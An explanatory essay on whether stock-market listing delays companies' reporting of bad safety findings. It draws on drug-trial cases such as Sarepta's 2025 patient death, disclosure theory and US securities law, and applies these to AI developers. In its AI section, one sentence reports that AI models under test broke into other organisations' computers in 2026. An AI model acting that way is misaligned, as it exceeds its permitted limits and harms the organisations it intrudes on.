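# Do stock markets delay the reporting of bad safety findings? Evidence from drug companies and its lessons for AI incidents

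## Safety findings, drug trials and what a stock listing changes

A company that develops a drug is usually the first to learn that the drug can cause serious harm. It pays for the trials, collects reports from doctors and decides, within legal limits, whom to tell and when. Many drug developers are listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and bad news can cut the share price by a third in a day. This naturally raises the suspicion that they delay reporting bad findings. Drug trials leave dated records, so researchers in medicine, accounting and finance have been able to test parts of that suspicion. The same suspicion now falls on developers of artificial intelligence (AI), which also test their own products for serious harms. Two of the largest listed their shares in 2026.

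A *safety finding* is a result or event that suggests a product can do serious harm. It may come from a planned test or from ordinary use, and it can emerge at many points before a drug goes on sale.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Testing begins in the laboratory and in animals, so organ damage in laboratory animals is about the earliest safety finding a drug can have. *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014) explains that the developer must show the results of these tests to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and describe the trials it wants to run in people. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, FDA reviewers then have 30 days to read the plan. If the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk, they can order a clinical hold, which delays or stops it, though they seldom do.

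Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. It tests how much of the drug people can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and produces most of the safety data. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

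Bad news is the usual outcome of drug development. Much of it has nothing to do with harm, since a drug can be safe but ineffective. Researchers who study late reporting often group findings of harm with findings that a drug doesn't work, so their results may not hold for safety findings alone.

Larger trials matter because rare harms often don't show up in small ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. In a phase 2 trial with 300 patients, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. With 3,000 patients it is about 95%, but the researchers may still see only one case and attribute it to chance. A company with a dangerous drug can therefore honestly report that it found no serious harm in phase 2.

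If phase 3 goes well, the developer applies for approval. The application contains all the animal and human data, according to a fact sheet from the Florida Department of Health, and an FDA team evaluates the research on safety and effectiveness. The reviewers may spot a danger that the company missed or played down. If the agency decides not to approve the drug as submitted, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. If it approves the drug, sales begin and the number of people exposed can rise from thousands to millions. Some harms appear only then, in what the FDA calls phase 4 trials or in reports from doctors and patients.

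### Who hears, and when

A safety finding matters to four groups. Patients and their doctors need it most urgently, to decide whether to start or continue a treatment. The regulator needs it to decide whether a trial or sales should continue, and developers must tell the FDA about serious side effects while a trial is running. Researchers and the public can look in an open registry, chiefly the US government's website ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2007, the law has required companies to post the results of many trials there, generally within a year of completion. Investors learn of findings through press releases, conference calls and official filings. Securities law requires companies to tell them only what is "material", which broadly means important enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

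These channels have different deadlines, so a company can meet all of them and still publish the registry entry a year after telling the regulator.

Delay can be measured in two parts. The *detection lag* is the time between an event and the company noticing it. The *disclosure lag* is the time between the company noticing the event and telling a given audience, so a single finding has one detection lag but a separate disclosure lag for each audience. A long detection lag may be nobody's fault, or it may mean that the company did not look very hard, whereas a long disclosure lag means that the company chose to wait or neglected to report.

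A death in the summer of 2025 shows how much the lags can differ. Sarepta Therapeutics, a listed company in Massachusetts, makes gene therapies, which use a modified virus to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. In the first half of that year, two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving its approved product, Elevidys. A 51-year-old man received a different Sarepta therapy, SRP-9004, in a phase 1 trial. He was in hospital within two months and died of liver failure 80 days after treatment, according to the FDA (2025).

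Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) states that the company told the FDA of the man's life-threatening condition on 20 June and of his death on 3 July. It had also told clinicians and the leaders of patient groups, on dates the letter does not give. On 16 July the company held a call for investors about a restructuring in which it dropped most of its programme for the man's disease, including SRP-9004, but it did not mention the death. The shares rose almost 20% the next day, from $18.38 to $21.97, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Third gene therapy death sends Sarepta shares lower*. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets, quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta Reports a Third Gene-Therapy Related Patient Death*, wrote that the only risk they could see ahead was a third death among Elevidys patients.

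That evening, after the New York market closed, the trade publication BioCentury broke the news in *Third death from a Sarepta gene therapy* (2025). By midday on 18 July, Sarepta's shares had fallen by more than 33%.

The man died in June, so if he was still alive when Sarepta made its first report, the FDA knew of the death within 13 days. That period includes both the detection lag and the disclosure lag, which Sarepta's dates do not separate. Reporting the death to the FDA did not promptly inform the public. Investors learned of it from journalists 14 days after the FDA did, and the FDA issued its own statement on 18 July, 15 days after receiving the report.

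Sarepta's chief executive, Douglas Ingram, told investors on 18 July that the death had been "neither material nor central" to the earlier call, according to Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*. In support of his view, the trial had finished dosing, and the company had decided to drop the therapy for other reasons. But SRP-9004 and Elevidys use the same virus to deliver their genes, and Sarepta's share price fell by a third in less than a day, which is hard to explain if the news did not matter to investors. The death does not account for the whole fall, because on the same day the head of the FDA said he was considering whether Elevidys should stay on the market.

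### What a listing changes

The most visible change is a share price that moves every trading day. Singh, Rocafort and colleagues (2022), in *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, measured how share prices responded to 13,807 trial outcomes at 379 listed US companies between 2000 and 2020. They calculated the abnormal return, which is the difference between a share's actual return and the return predicted by a statistical model fitted to a year of earlier trading. When a trial missed its main goal, the shares lost 1.97% on average on the day the results first came out. Shares fell 0.75% on the day the last patient finished when a trial ended early over safety, and rose 5.31% when a trial ended early because the drug was plainly working.

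Those average moves are probably too small to frighten a large company with many products into silence. Of the factors Singh and colleagues examined, the type of company made the most difference to the size of the move, with young biotechnology firms' shares moving more than those of big pharmaceutical companies. In their example of two coronavirus vaccines, Moderna's shares rose 35% in a day on early phase 1 data, while Pfizer's rose 9.2% on phase 3 data, which is far stronger evidence. If the share price does tempt companies to hold back findings, the temptation should be concentrated in firms that depend on one or two products. This kind of event study also misses findings that companies keep entirely to themselves, because they have no announcement date and don't move the share price.

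US listed companies also have to file quarterly and annual reports, and they usually hold a call with each set of results. Executives therefore face questions on fixed days, and if they stay silent about a known problem, the omission is conspicuous later. Banks and brokers employ analysts to follow the company. On Sarepta's call of 18 July, analysts repeatedly asked whether there were other deaths they should know about, and management repeatedly said no.

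Listed companies commonly pay executives and staff partly in shares, and unlisted companies do too. But listed shares have buyers on every trading day, so delaying bad news by a few weeks can be worth money to the person who makes that decision.

A stock listing also exposes a company to shareholder lawsuits. If its share price falls sharply when bad news comes out, people who bought before the fall can sue together, alleging that the company misled them. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 121 of these suits in the first half of 2026. Leaving aside four that concerned mergers, a quarter were against biotechnology, pharmaceutical and healthcare companies, and the typical share-price drop behind a suit was 23%. Fifteen concerned AI, nearly as many as in all of 2025. An unlisted company faces little risk of such suits from shareholders, but others can still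 take it to court. *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings. OpenAI responded that it had industry-leading protections in place.

Daily share prices and share-based pay therefore give listed companies reasons to delay reporting bad safety findings, but scrutiny from analysts and the risk of lawsuits make delay dangerous.

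### Three questions in one

Whether stock markets delay bad safety findings is really three questions, and people often offer evidence on one as if it settled another.

*Do companies report bad news later than good?* This can be tested by sorting trials by outcome and comparing how soon their results appeared. If the bad results took longer, somebody was reluctant to report them. But a university hospital with no share price to protect may be just as reluctant, because its researchers care about their reputations and would rather write up a success.

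*Do listed companies report later than unlisted ones?* This question is the one directly about stock markets, and answering it requires comparing companies with different kinds of owners. It is also by far the hardest to study, because unlisted companies publish little about their finances and researchers tend to leave them out. In HEC Paris' *What Influences Pharmaceutical Companies to Disclose Clinical Trial Results... Or Not?*, an interview about a study of results posted between 2008 and 2014, the accounting professor Vedran Capkun says that the sample included only firms whose financial information the team could get. Capkun and colleagues found no strong evidence that investors' preferences influenced the decision to post. This result concerns differences among such firms, so it cannot show the effect of listing itself.

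*Do reporting laws shorten the delay?* To answer this, we can compare times or places with a legal duty to report and those without one. Capkun's team saw a peak in postings just before the one-year deadline, even though the government had imposed no fines in the first seven years of the rule. The peak may mean that a deadline works without penalties, or that companies wait as long as they are allowed to. Either way, a law might shorten delays that the stock market did not cause. This may well be the most useful of the three questions for anyone deciding what to require of companies.

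The Sarepta case involves one death at one company, which is too little evidence to answer any of these questions, but it does show why their answers can differ. The FDA heard early because the law required a report, and investors heard late because the company judged that nothing required it to tell them. But investors also got the chief executive to answer questions within a day of the story breaking, on a call that an unlisted company would not have held.

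### AI developers and the stock exchange

A *dangerous-capability finding* is a test result showing that an AI model can carry out, or substantially help with, a task such as launching a cyberattack or making a weapon. An *AI incident* is a real-world event in which an AI system harmed someone or acted outside the limits its developer had set. In 2026, for example, models under test broke into other organisations' computers. AI developers report their safety tests mainly in a *system card*, a document they usually publish when they release a model.

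Several of the leading developers were listed companies by December 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, began trading on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on an exchange. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic was therefore unlisted for most of the year, though it was preparing a prospectus.

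OpenAI is still unlisted. It had confidentially filed draft papers by July, then ruled out a listing in 2026 while its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year, and the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors after lowering both that sum and its target valuation (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Outsiders still cannot see its full financial results (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). OpenAI has no daily share price, but it has investors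 to win over and a planned listing to protect, so it is a poor example of a company unaffected by the stock market.

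## Why a listed company might hold back bad news, or hurry it out

In theory, a company should gain nothing by keeping quiet about bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose investors know that a company has the result of a safety test. Depending on the result, the company is worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. It can publish the result or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one, perhaps because an auditor would catch it. If all such companies stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, 50, so every company worth more than 50 would publish. The silent ones would then be worth 25 on average, so those worth between 25 and 50 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats at 12.5, at 6.25 and so on, until only a company with the worst possible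 result has nothing to gain by publishing.

In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022), a study of drug trials, notes that complete unravelling, where companies disclose everything, is rare. Economists have two main explanations: outsiders may not know whether a company has any news, and publishing the news may harm the company.

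### Hiding among companies with nothing to report

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back news that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. Dye's explanation is that investors can't tell a company withholding a bad result from one that has no result yet, because the second can't prove it has none. Investors therefore value the company with the bad result more highly than they would if they knew the result.

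The model has an exact solution when all values on a scale from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A company has a finding with probability p. It publishes findings worth more than t, the *withholding threshold*, and keeps the rest to itself because it gains by staying silent.

To find t, work out what a silent company is worth on average. Out of all companies, a share 1 − p are silent because they have no finding, and these are worth 1/2 on average. A further share pt are silent because their finding is worth less than t, and these are worth t/2 on average. Taking both groups together, the average is

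[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company whose finding is worth exactly t gets the same price whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

At p = 0.75 the square root is 0.5, so t = 0.25/0.75, or one third. On the scale of 0 to 100, companies withhold findings worth less than 33.3. Counting the companies in a group of 400 confirms this. In that group, 100 companies have no finding and are worth 50 on average. The other 300 have one, and the worst 100 of these stay silent and are worth 16.7 on average. The 200 silent companies are therefore worth 33.3 on average, which equals the threshold. At p = 0.96 the same formula gives 0.16/0.96, so companies withhold only findings worth less than 16.7.

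| Chance that a company has a finding (p) | Companies withhold findings worth less than | Companies hiding a finding, out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46.4 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 41.4 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 0.96 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 9 |

A company can hide less when outsiders know it has run a test, even if they don't know the result. Trial registries provide this information by requiring companies to list each trial when it starts. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, makes the point more generally: a company can hide bad news only to the extent that outsiders doubt it has any news. Outsiders need to know which companies ran tests, though. If more companies run tests but nobody knows which ones, the threshold falls, but the number of hidden findings keeps rising until p reaches 0.75, as the last column shows.

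The analysts who kept asking Sarepta about other deaths were trying to remove this kind of doubt, because a company takes a much bigger risk by falsely answering "no" to a direct question than by staying silent about a death nobody has asked about.

In the model, companies still withhold the worst third of findings at p = 0.75 if the values run from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, because investors mark down silent companies in proportion. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove the equivalent for values that follow a bell curve. A small biotechnology firm has more to lose from a failed trial than a large drug company, but that alone doesn't mean it will hide a larger share of its findings. That would take another cause, such as what its managers stand to lose personally.

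### When publishing has a cost

In the other classic model, which Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, everyone knows that the company has news, but publishing it costs a fixed amount c. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or the damage from competitors reading the announcement. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is 2c. If publishing costs 10, a company worth 20 nets 10 by publishing. The silent companies, worth between 0 and 20, also average 10, so companies worth less than 20 stay silent.

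Economists disagree about which model suits drug trials. Smith favours Dye's, because outsiders can't predict when trial results will arrive, and a company whose successful drug will have a secure monopoly loses little by letting competitors read about it. But Kao found that competition matters a good deal, since the approval of a promising rival drug made companies 13% less likely to report their trial results. She treated the approval as a sudden increase in competition and compared trial reporting before and after it with reporting for other diseases.

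Kao also gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that 80 million patients had used. Its maker, Merck, found signs of increased heart attack risk in a trial years before it withdrew the drug. Kao cites press reports that the company held the findings back because it feared Vioxx would compare badly with Celebrex, Pfizer's rival drug.

Merck was a listed company, but an unlisted company would have had the same reason to protect its sales. Fear of losing sales can therefore explain silence at either kind of company, so evidence that a company hid a finding doesn't show that its share price was the motive.

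### Waiting for somebody else's bad news

In both models, a company decides only once whether to disclose, whereas a real company can wait. In 2011, Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer modelled when companies disclose if outside news is on its way. Suppose investors value silent drug companies at 33, and one of them has a finding that makes it worth only 30, so it stays silent. Then a competitor reports that a similar drug has damaged patients' livers, and investors lower their value for every silent company in the field to 20. The company can now raise its share price by publishing its bad finding.

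If many companies are in this position, their bad news comes out together. Good news doesn't cluster in the same way, because companies publish most of it when they get it. Acharya's *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* cites research showing that profit warnings cluster within an industry and that companies issue them earlier when markets are doing poorly.

Companies also stay silent in some cases that simpler models miss, because they can disclose later but can't undo a disclosure. A company worth 40 could gain 7 points by publishing today, but if important outside news is due next week, it may prefer to wait in case that news lifts the market's valuation of silent companies above 40. Acharya describes an "information blackout" in which companies volunteer nothing until the expected news comes out.

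DeMarzo said in an interview with Rigoglioso (2012), *Peter DeMarzo*, that companies that disclose bad news in bad times can blame outside events more and their own performance less. This is a form of *bundling*, which means releasing bad news alongside other news or when few people are watching. *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts* reports that managers time their gloomy forecasts to coincide with scheduled economic news. Share prices fell no less as a result, so managers may overestimate how distracted investors are. They may also hope to reduce the cost of a lawsuit, since other news released at the same time makes it harder to tell how much of a fall their own news caused.

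Clustered disclosures are weak evidence that any particular company was hiding something. When one company reports a liver injury, others have a reason to re-examine their own patients, and some will find cases they had missed. The competitor's news then shortens their detection lag. The run of disclosures by AI companies in 2026 could likewise reflect withheld findings or new searches prompted by other companies' news.

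### Pay, careers and lawsuits

Managers have more reason to withhold bad news when they care more about the current share price. In the two-period model in *Disclosing a Random Walk* (2023), managers who put more weight on the first period's share price withhold more in that period. Managers paid in shares that vest quickly, meaning that they can soon be sold, can gain by delaying bad news until after they sell, whereas managers who must hold their shares for years bear the loss when the news comes out. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* raises this concern about quick vesting. It also cites earlier work in which managers with more of their pay in shares disclosed more, so share-based pay doesn't always encourage secrecy.

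Billings and Cedergren (2015), in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, examined whether managers' silence about bad news was connected to their own share trades. From 107,307 quarterly earnings announcements by US companies after October 2000, they picked out the companies whose next quarter would disappoint investors. Of these, 74% gave no warning. Even among companies that had recently made a habit of publishing forecasts, 52% gave none. The more shares managers sold in the two weeks after an announcement, the less likely they were to have included a warning in it. Some of the silent managers surely didn't yet know that the next quarter would be bad, so the 74% overstates deliberate silence. But that would not explain why managers who gave no warning tended to sell more shares.

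Managers also worry about their jobs. If they delay bad news, good news may arrive to offset it, and they may never have to disclose it. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes a study by Stephen Baginski, John Campbell and colleagues of chief executives' severance pay, which they get if the company dismisses them. Executives whose severance pay was in the top half, at around $8 million or more, released bad news as promptly as good news, while those with less delayed the bad news. Companies may differ in other ways that affect both severance pay and openness, but the finding fits the idea that fear of dismissal causes some of the delay.

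Lawsuits are the main pressure on managers to disclose bad news early, because shareholders who bought at an inflated price have a stronger complaint if the company knew the truth at the time. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, tested this on 93 companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange between 1981 and 1990. Early announcements about earnings were rare, at about one for every ten quarterly results. But 25% of companies told investors in advance when the coming results were very bad, compared with 6% when they were very good. Companies tended to give good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings per share, and bad news as a description in words of the current quarter.

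Warning early may lower a company's risk of being sued, but the effect is hard to measure because companies are readier to warn when the news is worse, and worse news draws more lawsuits. For that reason, Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies had spoken early more often in quarters that led to lawsuits. Later researchers tried to separate the effect of warning from the effect of the news itself. Dain Donelson, John McGinnis and colleagues found that companies warning in the last few weeks of a quarter were 45 times more likely to face shareholder suits than those warning in the first few weeks, according to IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011). Donelson acknowledged that they couldn't see when a company got its bad news, so the late group may include companies that had only just found out. Billings and Cedergren compared companies that were sued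 with similar ones that weren't, and found that staying silent and having managers who sold shares each raised the risk of a lawsuit, and that the two together raised it further. A warning still gave some protection to companies whose managers had sold.

This evidence doesn't carry over directly to safety findings. Almost all of it concerns earnings, which a listed company has to report within weeks whether or not its managers want to. A company that keeps quiet about a bad quarter therefore has to reveal it on a known date, and lawyers can see the share price fall. A rare side effect may stay hidden for years or for ever, and if managers expect it to, the threat of a lawsuit deters them much less. Investors also know that every company has some idea of how its quarter is going, but they often can't tell whether a trial has produced a worrying result. For both reasons, a safety finding should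 be easier to hold back than a bad quarter.

### Do managers hold bad news back on average?

Researchers rarely know when managers learned something, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked at how much share prices moved when news was announced. Suppose a company learns three good things and three bad things, each worth 1% of its share price. If managers release the good news as it arrives but hold the bad news and release it all at once, the share price will rise by 1% three times and fall by 3% once. Larger reactions to bad announcements than to good ones would therefore be a sign that managers delay bad news.

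Kothari and colleagues measured the abnormal return around announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. Share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, and the researchers concluded that managers delay bad news on average. *The Effect of News*, a review, reports that the gap narrowed after the US adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure in 2000, which requires companies to give important news to all investors at the same time.

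This is consistent with Skinner's findings, because managers can withhold bad news for two months and still warn investors a week before the results. Skinner counted that as a warning, but it would show up as delay in the price test.

The price test can mislead because a large fall may have some other cause. In Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan's (2011) model, companies disclose only very good and very bad news, and investors respond more strongly to the bad even though managers have not been saving it up. *The Effect of News* objects that the whole inference relies on investors drawing rational conclusions from what a company has and hasn't announced. The apparent benefit of Regulation Fair Disclosure also looks doubtful. Around the time the rule came in, managers began to forecast ranges instead of exact figures and to issue forecasts together with quarterly results. Once Baginski, Campbell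 and colleagues allowed for those changes, the rule seemed to have had little effect on delay.

*Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the original finding, using a different method. It infers hidden bad news from short selling, which doesn't depend on the company's announcements. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The paper takes an unexplained excess of short selling as a sign that managers had bad news. Companies with more of this excess disclosed less bad news. The tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was high and stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price, both of which fit the theory.

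The reply most relevant to reporting laws comes from Japan. US companies choose whether to publish forecasts, so the American studies miss those that don't. On the Tokyo Stock Exchange, nearly every listed company publishes a forecast with its annual results. It must then issue a revision during the year if it expects sales to change by 10% or more, or earnings by 30% or more. *Do managers really disclose bad news early?* (Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the price test to 18,053 Japanese forecasts from 2009 to 2022. Share prices reacted less to downward revisions than to upward ones, the reverse of the American result. The paper concluded that Japanese managers disclose bad news early, because investors have a forecast that makes silence noticeable and because managers can't legally wait for the year to improve.

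Japan and the US differ in many ways besides this rule, and the Japanese study has the weaknesses of the price test. But the companies in both countries were listed, so if managers delay bad news in one country and hurry it out in the other, a stock listing alone can't determine how quickly it comes out.

### How far trial results move the shares

The same comparison can be made for drug trials, which none of these studies covered. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) examined 24 announcements of trial results by seven large US drug companies between January 2011 and May 2013. Sixteen were good and eight were bad, with failures to work and harms to patients counted together. From two trading days before the announcement to the day itself, the median cumulative abnormal return was a rise of 0.8% for good results and a fall of 2.0% for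 bad ones. By the next day the rise had shrunk to 0.4%, no longer distinguishable from chance, while the fall was still 1.7%.

Singh and colleagues later found a similar fall, 1.97%, for trials that missed their main goal, in a sample hundreds of times larger. An executive with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 from a 2% fall and about $1.7 million from a fall of a third, like Sarepta's.

Hwang's result appears to fit the pattern that Kothari and colleagues took as a sign of delay, but it includes only eight bad announcements, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 9.1% to a rise of 0.7%. All eight also concerned phase 3 trials, where a failure can write off years of spending, while eleven of the sixteen good announcements came from phases 1 and 2. Hwang found no significant difference between phases, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real one.

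That imbalance may be more informative than the price reactions. Nine of the good announcements concerned phase 2 trials, and none of the bad ones did. The FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs get through phase 2, so we would expect about eighteen failures alongside nine successes. Large companies may have thought early failures too minor to announce, or preferred not to mention them. Hwang also excluded announcements made within two days of other major company news, so the sample would have missed any failure announced alongside a merger or a resignation.

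## What securities law makes a company say

US law doesn't require listed companies to announce bad news as soon as they learn of it. What a company must say depends on the kind of news, what it has already told investors, and whether it or its executives are trading its shares. An invented case shows how a company's lawyer would apply these rules.

Suppose a listed biotechnology company is testing its only drug, a migraine treatment, in a phase 2 trial. It gives the drug to 300 patients and a placebo to another 300. On 20 August it learns that two patients on the drug have liver failure and nobody on the placebo does. Its doctors suspect the drug is the cause. The company tells the FDA, as it must, and then asks its lawyer what it has to tell investors.

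### Whether the finding is material

Most of the rules cover only material information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court defined what counts as material when shareholders sue over misleading statements. Basic had publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the company announced the merger missed the higher price and sued. The Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance as bright line test for materiality*). When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

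Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the liver failures will end the migraine drug, which makes up 80% of the small company's value. The expected loss is 20% of that value. At a large company where the same drug makes up 2% of the value, the expected loss is 0.5%. Courts don't actually do this calculation, but the finding would very likely be material at the small company and quite possibly not at the large one, although the danger to patients is the same.

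The company might reply that two cases prove nothing. If the drug were harmless, each case would be equally likely to occur in either group, so both would occur in the drug group one time in four. Four out of four would occur there one time in 16, and five out of five one time in 32. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this chance is below 5%, which would take five cases, all in the drug group. If the law used that standard, a company could dismiss four liver failures as immaterial.

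The Supreme Court rejected the statistical significance standard in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a homeopathic cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance requirement in 10b-5 action*. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Matrixx publicly called any suggestion of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". After a television programme reported the problem in February 2004, the shares fell 24% in a day, from $13.05 to $9.94, and shareholders sued.

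According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court determines materiality standard adverse event reports*, the company argued that without a test of statistical significance, companies would feel pressed to disclose every report of harm and would flood the market with unreliable information. The Court unanimously disagreed. A report that a patient fell ill isn't enough by itself, but "the source, content, and context of the reports" can add the weight needed. In the migraine case, the suspicions of the company's own doctors and the rarity of liver failure among people with migraine would both count.

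The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether Matrixx had committed fraud. It also did not create a duty to publish reports of harm. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the Court stressed that a company may withhold even material reports unless it says something about the product that would be misleading without them.

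### Rules with a deadline

Listed companies must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. These events include bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a chief executive, but not trial results or the death of a patient. Drug companies often report trial results on the form anyway, under headings meant for voluntary announcements.

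A few safety events are on the list. Mining companies must report some safety orders, such as an inspector's order to withdraw miners from imminent danger. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to report material cyber incidents. For a cyber incident, the four days start when the company decides it is material, and the company must not unreasonably delay that decision.

A similar rule for patient deaths would have required Sarepta to disclose the death by 10 July 2025, four business days after it told the FDA and six days before the investor call in which it didn't mention the death. But if the rule had covered only material deaths, Sarepta could have argued, as it later did, that this one wasn't material.

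Besides Form 8-K, a listed company files three quarterly reports a year, each due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, and an annual report. It must use these reports to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect its sales or income, and to update its list of risks if they have materially changed. If the migraine company filed its last quarterly report on 9 August, the next isn't due until November, so the liver failures could stay out of its filings for almost three months.

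Regulation Fair Disclosure can force an earlier announcement, but only if the company first tells certain people, including brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who seem likely to trade on the news. The rule doesn't cover doctors or patient groups, so it doesn't stop a company from warning clinicians before it tells the market, as Sarepta did.

### When silence becomes unlawful

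Outside those deadlines, the main constraint is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It forbids false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the company's statements misleading. For years, courts disagreed about whether a company could also break the rule by leaving required information out of a report.

The Supreme Court settled this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, which threatened the market for that oil. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its share-offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued on the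 grounds that Macquarie should have reported the threat as a known trend.

The Court ruled unanimously that shareholders can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing. They have to show a half-truth, a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out something critical. The Court repeated a line from *Basic*: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." The SEC can still punish a company for leaving required information out of a report.

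For the migraine company, the position after 20 August would be roughly this, assuming that the finding is material:

| What happens | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The company says nothing, and nobody who knows of the finding trades | Lawful until a report is due |
| An analyst asks about liver injuries, and the company answers "no comment" | Generally treated like silence |
| The company says that the trial "remains on schedule" | Arguable, since investors may or may not take this as a comment on safety |
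| The company says that "patients are tolerating the drug well" | Probably an unlawful half-truth, even if 298 of the 300 are |
| The company says that it knows of no serious safety problems | Unlawful, because it is false |
| The finance chief, knowing of the finding, sells shares | Unlawful insider trading, even if the company has said nothing |
| The company sells new shares with a prospectus that omits a finding it had to include | Buyers can sue over the omission itself |

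To win under Rule 10b-5, shareholders must also show that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. Even so, cautious lawyers often advise companies to say nothing between reports, because a reassuring statement carries a legal risk that silence doesn't. The rule therefore does little to get bad news to investors sooner, though it does protect them from deception.

The ban on insider trading removes some of the profit from delay. Until a material finding is public, insiders who know of it may not trade the company's shares, and the company may not buy back its own shares. Many companies also bar insiders from trading for a period before each announcement of financial results. One study cited in the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) found that these periods start 46 days before the announcement on average. But a manager who sells no shares can still benefit from delay by keeping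 a job or a bonus for longer.

The rule on share offerings puts the most pressure on a company that stays silent. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly offered shares can sue if the offering documents omit a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to point to a misleading statement or prove that the company meant to deceive them. Biotechnology companies without a product on sale often raise money by selling new shares. If the migraine company has to sell shares before its cash runs out in October, it can't safely keep quiet until November. A stock listing may therefore speed up the reporting of bad findings at some of the small companies with the strongest reasons to hide them.

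### Misdescribed trial results

The SEC has penalised drug developers for how they described their results. In 2018 it charged Clovis Oncology over its 2015 claim to investors that its lung cancer drug worked in 60% of patients. That figure included tumour responses that later scans hadn't confirmed, and according to the SEC, the company's own data put the real rate at 42% and falling. Clovis raised about $298 million from a share sale before it corrected the figure, and its shares fell by about 70% after the correction. It paid a $20 million penalty, less than 7% of what it had raised, and its chief executive paid $250,000. Clovis had already settled a shareholder lawsuit for $142 million, mostly in its own shares.

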